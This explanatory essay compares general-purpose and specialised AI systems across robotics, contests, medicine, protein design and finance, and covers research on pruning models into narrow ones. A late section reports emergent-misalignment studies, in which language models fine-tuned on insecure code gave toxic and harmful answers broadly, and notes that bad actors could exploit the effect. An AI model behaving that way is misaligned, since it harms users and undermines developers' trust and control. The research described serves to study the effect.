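The final SEAgent is a generalist with one set of weights, so direct training did worse because of the training method, not because the network lacked capacity. The successful method resembles Gato's, in which specialists explore and the generalist learns from their successes. GEA benefited from mixed data in imitation learning, where the targets are fixed. In reinforcement learning, an agent generates its own data, and poor early attempts at one task can leave it with little to learn from. That may be why joint training was harder for SEAgent, though the results don't prove it.

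### General-purpose models and robots in late 2026

The range of approaches to robots has grown since Gato. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes two Google systems. SayCan, from 2022, used a language model only to plan. The model could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. A year later, Google took a model that already handled text and images and fine-tuned it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, produced the gripper's positions directly. Engineers call this type a *vision-language-action model*.

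Google DeepMind's current version is Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on November 10 as the company's most capable model of this type (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In its July predecessor, one model could already control a humanoid's whole body, but Constantin reported that its dexterity lagged behind (*Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, 2026). Google tested the new version on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, and found success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

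A humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. One model kept track of the workflow, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Google did not disclose the number of trials. The pilot is good evidence that such models can do useful factory work, but it tested only one job and used two sets of weights.

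General-purpose language models have meanwhile begun to control robots directly. Soon after its release in September, GPT-6 Astra briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models. It specified exact positions for the gripper, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another report in Chinese, describes tests of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2 percent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. By late November, language models held the top two places in the robot index of Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

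Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

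GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got a whole load of laundry into the washing machine, and the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. The models seem better at working out what to do than at handling awkward objects.

Gato needed new weights to adapt to a task, but these models adapted by writing notes and programs for themselves, which makes them considerably more flexible. The software between model and robot still matters a great deal, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In that setup, a narrower network may produce much of the movement while the language model makes the decisions.

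Speed is also still a problem. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds to work out its next movement, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, also cites internet delays and doubts about reliability where safety is at stake. Researchers disagree about how much this will matter. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could come to do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need its own small model in case the connection failed.

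## Specialised and general-purpose systems compared on the same tasks

Gato played Atari worse than a network of the same design trained only on Atari, which suggests that broader training reduces skill. Four years later GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, briefly beat specialised robot models at controlling robots, which suggests the opposite. Comparisons in other fields have also had mixed results, and in most of them the systems differed in much more than the breadth of their training.

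### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI specialised its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1, a language model, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To make the specialised version, o1-ioi, engineers continued o1's training on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The paper reports the effect of each step.

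For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs. Ordinary software ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched. Grouping saves submissions because programs that behave alike will probably pass or fail together. The software then ranked the groups using a scoring formula tuned on earlier Olympiads and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

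OpenAI measured the gains in simulated contests from the website CodeForces, which rates programmers much as chess players are rated.

| System | CodeForces rating | Human competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
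| o3, without the procedure | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, 134 from extra training and 407 from the selection procedure. The next general model, o3, was rated 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. From about 1,000 candidates, the engineers submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check a fast program's answers against those of a slower, simpler one, so it did some of the checking that people had designed for o1-ioi.

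The improvement from o1 to o1-ioi is good evidence that specialising a given model helps. o3's higher score shows that a better general model can overtake a specialised one, but not that generality made it better. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and used newer data for the version it tested on the Olympiad problems. It published no specialised version of o3, which might have scored higher still.

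By 2025 OpenAI no longer needed a specialised model to do well in programming contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that the company entered that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) with general-purpose reasoning models and finished behind only five of 330 human contestants. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, its models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company trained no model specifically for the contest and used no special software to select answers.

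Teams with weaker models still gain from specialising. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the open model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI. The method, much like o1-ioi's, generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. The model's weights stayed general, and only the software around them was specific to the contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a more thorough specialisation, in which the model is trained further on selected contest problems and synthetic reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for working when run.

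### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method to learn to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

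A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Both now used language models that read the problems in English and wrote their solutions in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. A few weeks later OpenAI used the same model, without modification, in the team that achieved a gold-medal result in programming at the IOI, and it was the team's strongest member.

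DeepMind's entry was less purely general, because it was a version of Gemini with additional training on theorem-proving. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions and some hints for Olympiad problems. The problems also differed between the two years, and language models had improved greatly in between. The results show that a specialised prover was no longer necessary for gold, but not how well AlphaProof would have done with another year's development.

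The first perfect score came in July 2026 from dots-note-3.0, a model developed by the Chinese social media company RedNote. Chen describes it as the lightest of three related models that RedNote tailored to different uses and computing budgets. It is therefore part of a broader family rather than a separate kind of system like AlphaProof. It may still owe much to training aimed at mathematics, however, and a perfect score in one subject is not a measure of how broad a model is.

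### Medical questions

Clinical assistants normally combine a language model with a search of medical sources. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fuller version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. It had three parts: 500 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 500 tasks that tested agreement with doctors' judgement, and 100 questions clinicians had asked during their work.

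In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf reports that the general models outperformed the clinical tools in all three comparisons. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4 percent (487 correct answers), GPT 94.2 percent, and both clinical tools about 89 percent (about 445 each). The gap between Gemini and the clinical tools is too large to attribute to chance. Doctors also rated the general models' answers to the clinicians' questions as more accurate, complete and clear. Wolf adds that when his department restricted models to chosen guidelines and papers, the answers did not necessarily improve and sometimes got worse.

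OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" failings in their method, according to AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'*. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but a later preprint also disagreed with the study. It used real queries to OpenEvidence, which doctors from the matching specialties graded, and OpenEvidence came out ahead on every measure, as iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* describes. (iatroX sells clinical software itself.)

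The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. Exam questions have settled answers and circulate widely online, so general models have probably been trained on many like them. People who use OpenEvidence have chosen it for the questions they ask, and its makers can tune it to those questions. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, raises the more important question of how any of these models affect patients, which neither kind of test measures.

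Even a clear win for one side would be weak evidence about narrow networks, because a clinical tool may run on a general model. The comparison is then between a language model restricted to medical sources and one that is not. The *Nature Medicine* result is evidence against the assumption that this restriction improves answers, but not evidence that a network trained only on medicine would do worse than a general one of the same size.

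### Protein design

General and specialised models are easier to tell apart in biology, because the specialised ones work directly on protein sequences and structures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human target proteins. A laboratory made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) showed evidence of binding. Every target had at least one success, but Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) notes that 18 of the 35 came from a single target and only one from the hardest.

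GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the sequence of amino acids (a protein's building blocks) for each shape, and two more specialised models selected which designs to test. The 10.9 percent success rate therefore reflects the combined work of four models. GPT-6.2 did better when it only had to write new sequences for known structures, with 85 percent of its designs for one target and 62 percent for another binding successfully.

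凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Reported rates for newer specialised models are higher still. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), small binding proteins from the research organisation Biohub succeeded 36 to 88 percent of the time. The three groups used different sets of targets and different ways of choosing what to test, so the higher rates may not mean that the specialised models are better. Some targets are much easier than others, as GPT-6.2's results show.

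Computer tests compare the models more directly, since they face the same problems. The figures below are OpenAI's.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein, PoseBusters test | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| The same task, Scarpino test | 92% (GPT-6.2) | 60% (DiffDock-L) |
| Building a protein around a required feature | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
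| Predicting a structure from its sequence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

OpenAI's general-purpose models scored well above one specialist system and far below another, so the gap between general and specialised systems varies even within protein science. GPT-6.2, the released model, scored slightly below RFdiffusion in the third row. OpenAI warns that some scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the test structures were public.

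Specialists in this field can also start from general models. In 2025 OpenAI developed the specialist model GPT-4b micro by taking a small version of its general model GPT-4o, already trained on general text, and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes how the training data placed each protein alongside information about its evolution and function.

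### Where small specialists win

Chess is the clearest case for specialists. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights only on chess, and it outplayed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much larger OpenAI text model of the time. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) uses chess to argue for specialised AI more broadly. But chess suits specialists unusually well, because a chess engine can label billions of positions, every position fits one format, and the network can use all its capacity for the game.

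But comparing that transformer with a chatbot does little to isolate the effect of breadth, because the chatbot's chess data is mainly scattered text, with nowhere near the billions of engine evaluations used to train the transformer. MAV, which learned from such evaluations, rated about the same as the chess-only model despite also playing other games. Tools complicate the comparison further, because a general model that can run code could call Stockfish and play better than either network. Its strength would then come from a specialised program outside its weights.

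In finance, the best-documented case of a specialised model outperforming general ones comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater, which used software from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, covers six document-sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor or finding where the boilerplate in an e-mail begins. Given a plain description of each task, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed with Bridgewater's investors only about half the time. Instructions written by experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2 percent.

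The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model, on human-labelled examples. The first labels came from outsiders and were often wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and sent Bridgewater's investors only the examples where its answers still differed from the labels, which avoided paying experts to check everything. On separate test documents, the final model had an error rate of 15.3 percent, about 30 percent lower than the 21.8 percent of the best general-purpose rival.

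The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that these are the companies' own results on their own test. Both companies have something to sell or promote. The size of the gain is still plausible, because the right answers were the private judgements of one firm's investors, which the general models could not have learned from public text. Written instructions gave those models part of this knowledge, but Qwen could learn the rest over thousands of weight updates. The test therefore compares a model that had the firm's examples with models that did not.

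A better comparison is with the starting model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 44.8 percent before fine-tuning and 84.7 percent afterwards. The architecture and number of weights stayed the same, so most of the difference must come from the examples and the training method. The specialist also handled all six jobs with one set of weights. Training on one job per batch, with the jobs taken in turn, scored about 12 percentage points higher than mixing the jobs within every batch.

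Bridgewater (2026) later reported a similar win at turning English questions into database queries, where its fine-tuned open model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. It also trained one model on two versions of the same examples, the original and one that experts had corrected. Training on the corrected version gave results 12 to 16 percent better on three other tests. The quality of the examples can matter a lot even when the model and the task stay the same.

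### Accuracy and cost per task

A specialist can be worth having even if it is no more accurate. Bridgewater's model cost 13.8 times less to run per task than the leading general models, because it is smaller. Specialising has a price of its own, however, since somebody has to label examples and run the training. If this costs F, each task costs c, a share e of the answers are wrong and a mistake costs m, then n tasks cost

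total = F + n·(c + e·m)

The fixed cost F is close to zero for a general model that is ready to use. Suppose F is $50,000 for the specialist and the general model costs 10 cents per document. If the specialist costs 13.8 times less per document, or about 0.7 cents, it saves 9.3 cents each time and pays for itself after about 540,000 documents. If each mistake also costs a dollar, the specialist saves another 6.5 cents per document at Bridgewater's error rates and pays for itself after about 317,000. A firm with a few thousand documents would do better with the general model. A new general model may also come out before the specialist has recovered its fixed cost.

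In *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), Noeri, a company that sells specialised models, makes the cost argument across eight tests. It adapted open general models to each test and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. The table gives the best score on each side and that version's cost per task.

| Test | Specialised | Cost | Best rival | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 66.0% | $0.13 | 55.4% | $0.52 |
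| Business operations | 50.4% | $0.02 | 35.8% | $0.39 |
| Legal work | 40.5% | $0.92 | 18.5% | $6.40 |
| Workflow automation | 67.8% | $0.49 | 56.0% | $0.35 |
| Healthcare | 66.1% | $0.02 | 61.0% | $0.01 |
| Drug discovery | 75.7% | $0.30 | 75.8% | $0.42 |
| Biology research | 80.0% | $0.08 | 81.4% | $0.13 |
| Medical records | 79.9% | $0.02 | 79.9% | $0.15 |

The specialists are clearly more accurate on five tests, and about as accurate but cheaper on the other three. The gap is largest on legal work. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.30 per completed task for the specialist and $35 for Claude Opus 5.5. Noeri chose the tests and the two rival models, neither of which was its maker's strongest.

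In Noeri's finance and law results too, the effect of more computation could be mistaken for the effect of specialising. The unmodified open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 48.7 percent at a running cost of about 1.8 cents per task. One specialised version scored 57.4 percent at 2.1 cents, and another scored 66.0 percent at 13.1 cents, about seven times the original cost. So roughly half of the total gain came at almost no extra running cost, and the rest came with much higher spending on each task. Even the first half has several possible causes, because Noeri changes the training data, the weights and the surrounding software together.

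### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the effect of breadth alone, researchers would train two networks with the same architecture and number of weights, one on the target task and the other on that task plus many more. They would tune both equally well and give both the same tools and the same amount of computation per answer. The test problems would be newer than all the training data, and graders would not know which network wrote each answer.

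Even this design requires a choice between equalising total training and equalising training on the target task, because no one can equalise both. Suppose there are ten tasks with a billion tokens of data each. If both networks see the target task's billion tokens once, the generalist trains on ten times as much data overall, and the comparison measures whether the other nine tasks help or hurt. If both networks instead train on ten billion tokens, the specialist can go through its own data ten times while the generalist goes through it once. That comparison measures how much performance on the target task drops when a fixed amount of training is spread over ten tasks, and it can favour the specialist even when the tasks don't interfere. Gato's Atari comparison left the same uncertainty.

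Most specialists today are fine-tuned generalists, and a more useful test for them is to fine-tune a copy of a general model, then compare the copy with the original on the target task and a wide range of others. OpenAI's step from o1 to o1-ioi and Bridgewater's work with Qwen both produced large gains on the target task. Neither company published the specialised model's results on unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether the gains came at the expense of other skills. Bridgewater's comparison with the leading general models would also be fairer if those models could be trained on the same expert labels. If they then matched the specialist's 84.7 percent, its lead would have come from private data, and its remaining advantage would be its lower price.

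## Making a narrow model on purpose

Most of today's specialist models are general models with some extra training, and their weights probably still hold much that their tasks don't require. If narrowness is a choice, developers should be able to make a network that does one task well and little else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated two obstacles to this in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

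One reason to make a narrow model is efficiency. A coding assistant doesn't need to know Roman history or recipes, and a smaller network without that knowledge would be cheaper to run. Michaud and colleagues also mention safety, since a narrow model may lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and may be easier to understand and verify. A system needs a wide range of skills to operate in the world on its own, so a collection of narrow tools might be easier to keep under human control.

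### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the safety argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of *services*, without needing a single all-purpose agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task.

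Drexler's main example is translation. The task starts with one text and ends with another, and even an excellent translator doesn't need to preserve itself or gather resources to do it. Drexler also separates development from use. A translation system does not need the ability to modify itself, so its developers can test a stable product before release. He acknowledges that criminals could use such services and that the services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

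These services are narrow in their tasks but not necessarily in their knowledge. Drexler expects that a translator would improve with knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and with training on ever larger collections of text. A language model that a company offers only as a translator would fit his description, even if the model could also write computer programs. Anyone who copied the weights or got around the company's restrictions could use its other skills. Michaud and colleagues tried for a stricter kind of narrowness, in which the weights lack the unwanted skills.

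### A task built from smaller tasks

The simplest way to get such weights would be to train a small network on that task alone. Michaud and colleagues tested this with *parity*. The parity of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. XOR, the task that no single threshold unit can compute, is the parity of two bits.

Each input in their experiment consists of *control bits* and *task bits*. Every control bit stands for a fixed group of task bits, and the right answer is the parity of all the groups whose control bits are on. Suppose there are six task bits, with group A in positions 1, 4 and 5 and group B in positions 2, 3 and 6. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 1 1, the answers are:

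| Control bits (A, B) | Task bits that count | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | all six | 5 | 1 |

The control bits select the task, like t in the AND/OR unit. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which group. The last row is a *composite* task, which joins two groups. Its answer is also the parity of the two simple answers, 1 and 0, so a network that has learned the simple tasks has already learned most of what the composite one requires.

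The main experiment used 64 task bits and four groups of four bits each. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, so the network had to compute the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each starting from different random weights, on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

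Neither lack of capacity nor lack of data can explain the failures. The 27 successful networks learned four other tasks as well, and they learned the composite task from far fewer examples than the unsuccessful networks received, since only a fifth of the mixed examples showed it.

### Why the simple tasks helped

A network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than guessing at parity. If it adds up 15 of the 16 relevant bits, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network is right half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Gradient descent does not try these sets one by one, but the numbers give an idea of how much harder the 16-bit parity is to find than the four-bit one.

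Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks use the simple parities to compute the composite one. The first hidden layer learns to compute the parity of each group, so the second only has to compute the parity of those four results. In the mixed training, the networks did learn the simple tasks before the composite one.

If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, and it did. With one hidden layer of the same width, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they took much longer. Widening that layer until the network had about as many weights as the two-layer version did not help, and 16 of 40 succeeded. But 16 or 19 successes are still far more than none, and these networks have no later layer in which to combine the parities, so some of the benefit of the mixture must have another source, which Michaud and colleagues did not identify.

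The benefit also depends on the tasks being related. In an earlier version of the problem, only one control bit is ever on, so no skill builds on another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how quickly a network learns each skill in that version. The formula depends on training time T and the skill's share of the data P only through their product, P·T, so a skill that makes up a tenth of the data should take ten times as long to learn as it would alone. Nam and colleagues set the formula's constant for learning speed using a network trained on a single skill, and could then predict when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. A developer who wants only one skill should therefore train on it alone if the skills are independent, but should include the related skills if they build on one another,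 as in the composite task.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that developers can train narrow models in many domains on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. AlphaZero's chess network, trained only on chess, is a better-documented case. Self-play may have given it something like a curriculum, since its early opponents were as weak as it was.

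The experiment shows that narrow training can fail even when a network has enough capacity and data. In that case a developer who wants a narrow model has to train a broader one first and then remove what isn't needed.

### Skills that share units

If each skill had its own units, a developer could easily remove unwanted skills by deleting their units. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They tried to remove one family's composite task while keeping the other's.

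To decide which units to delete, or *prune*, they gave each unit g an *ablation score*:

s_g = | average of (L − L_g) |

Here L is the loss on an example of the wanted task, and L_g is the loss on the same example after removing the unit. If removing one unit raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.50, its score is 0.30. If removing another raises the loss from 0.20 to only 0.21, that unit's score is 0.01, so it is removed first.

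Accuracy on the wanted task usually fell quickly as Michaud and colleagues pruned units. A short period of further training on that task restored it, even in networks that had lost many units. This training was too short to learn the task from scratch, so parts of the old computation must have survived the pruning. Parts of the unwanted skill often survived too, and a little training could often bring some of it back even after they had pruned as much as the wanted task allowed. The overlap between the two skills depended heavily on the random starting weights, and pruning did separate them in some networks.

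Two skills can share the same units in a network. For example, suppose one task needs the quantity a, another needs b, and the network has two units that compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b. The output layer can recover both quantities, since a = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/2. But each task relies on both units, so deleting either unit damages both tasks. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this arrangement, because the loss depends only on the outputs.

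### A penalty that empties whole units

Michaud and colleagues therefore changed the training. They continued to train on the wanted task, but added a *group lasso* penalty to the loss:

L + λ·R, where R = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers unit g's incoming and outgoing weights θᵢ. Its square root is the length of the vector of these weights, and the outer sum adds up the lengths for all units. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

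The square root makes the penalty smaller when fewer units do the same job. Suppose the network has to pass on a positive number x unchanged. A single unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 can do this, at a penalty of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. Two units can share the job, each passing on half of x with weights of about 0.71. Each has a penalty of √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, for a total of 2. The ordinary penalty on squared weights, which AlphaZero used, is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor one unit over two.

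After 10,000 steps of training with the group lasso, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network further without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The lasso penalty may not be the only cause, because training on the wanted task alone also leads to catastrophic forgetting of the other skill, which is useful here.

### Even digits

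Parity tasks are artificial, so Michaud and colleagues turned to the handwritten digits of MNIST and chose recognising even digits as the narrow task. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7 percent accuracy. They wanted a much smaller network that recognised even digits with at least 97 percent accuracy, and compared four ways to get one:

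- training a small network from random weights
- *distillation*, which trains a small network to copy the large one's output probabilities
- pruning the large network gradually with the group lasso
- pruning it all at once, then retraining it on even digits

Distillation gives the small network more information than the labels do. For a badly written 8, the label is only "8", while the large network might give 8 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.08. The small network can learn from these probabilities that the two digits look alike.

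Both pruning methods still beat distillation and training from scratch. They needed fewer training examples for a given number of hidden units and reliably produced smaller networks. The other two methods could not consistently reach 97 percent with fewer than 25 hidden units. Pruning hard at the start and then retraining often worked best, while the group lasso's results depended a lot on its settings.

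### A language model for Python

The last test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. The narrow task was to predict the next token in files written in Python, a programming language. Removing each unit in turn to measure its ablation score would have taken too long, so Michaud and colleagues used an estimate called an *attribution score*:

ŝ_g = | Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ)·(−θᵢ) |

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weights. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 0.2, setting the weight to zero should change the loss by 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. The score adds up these changes for all the weights in a unit and takes the absolute value of the total. The slopes only have to be calculated once to score every unit in the network.

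Pruning alone quickly made the model's predictions worse, but a modest amount of retraining on Python reversed most of the decline. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size. The comparison also leaves out the training that Llama itself required, so it applies to developers who already have a general model. This is now common because companies publish the weights of many such models.

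It made little difference which parts of Llama Michaud and colleagues removed. Pruning at random did more damage at first than pruning the lowest-scoring parts, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed half of the units and a fifth of the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. When the targeted version had recovered the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version had a loss of 1.301.

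This suggests that Llama has no separate set of "Python units", which fits the overlap in the parity networks. But the scores used for pruning may also have been inaccurate. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated scores correlated well with true ablation scores for units (0.80) but hardly at all for the residual stream (0.05), so the targeted pruning of the residual stream was close to random. Retraining may also have rebuilt what the pruning destroyed. Michaud and colleagues add that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

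They also tested the pruned Llama only on Python, and did not test the small digit networks on odd digits. The models were smaller, but nobody measured how much narrower they were. A developer who prunes a model for safety would need that measurement most, along with a test of how easily someone could train the missing skills back in.

Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes general models general. If a language model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they need into a small network. If its ability comes from a single algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to make, because it would need the whole algorithm. The parity networks fall between these two possibilities, since their skills are separate but share many units. It is still unknown where large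 language models fall.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is much easier than pruning, but it does not necessarily make a general model narrow. Fine-tuning on one task can even change a model's behaviour far outside that task.

In a 2025 experiment summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

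Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, and neither produced the effect. The first used secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. The second used insecure code presented as educational, so training on insecure code is not enough either. The context in which the assistant wrote the code seems to have mattered.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), later work has found emergent misalignment in model families of many sizes and with several methods of fine-tuning. The smallest change that produced it was a single *rank-1 adapter*, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a column and a row of new numbers, whose product is added to one grid of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. So fine-tuning can have broad effects even when it adjusts very few numbers.

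*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A handful of well-behaved examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but much of this came from a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of repair, citing two other papers that found quick ways to realign such models, but it also warns that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model broadly.

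Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured amount varies substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual tests do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes comparing each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and with a copy trained on similar but harmless data.

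Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One possible explanation is that skills share units, so changing a shared unit affects every skill that uses it, but the parity experiments did not test this. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning a model for one job changes only how it does that job, or that it removes the model's earlier skills.

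### How the European Union classifies a large one-task model

Whether a model is narrow also has legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that put a *general-purpose AI model* on the market have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act defines such a model partly by its "significant generality" and whether it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no way to measure either. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

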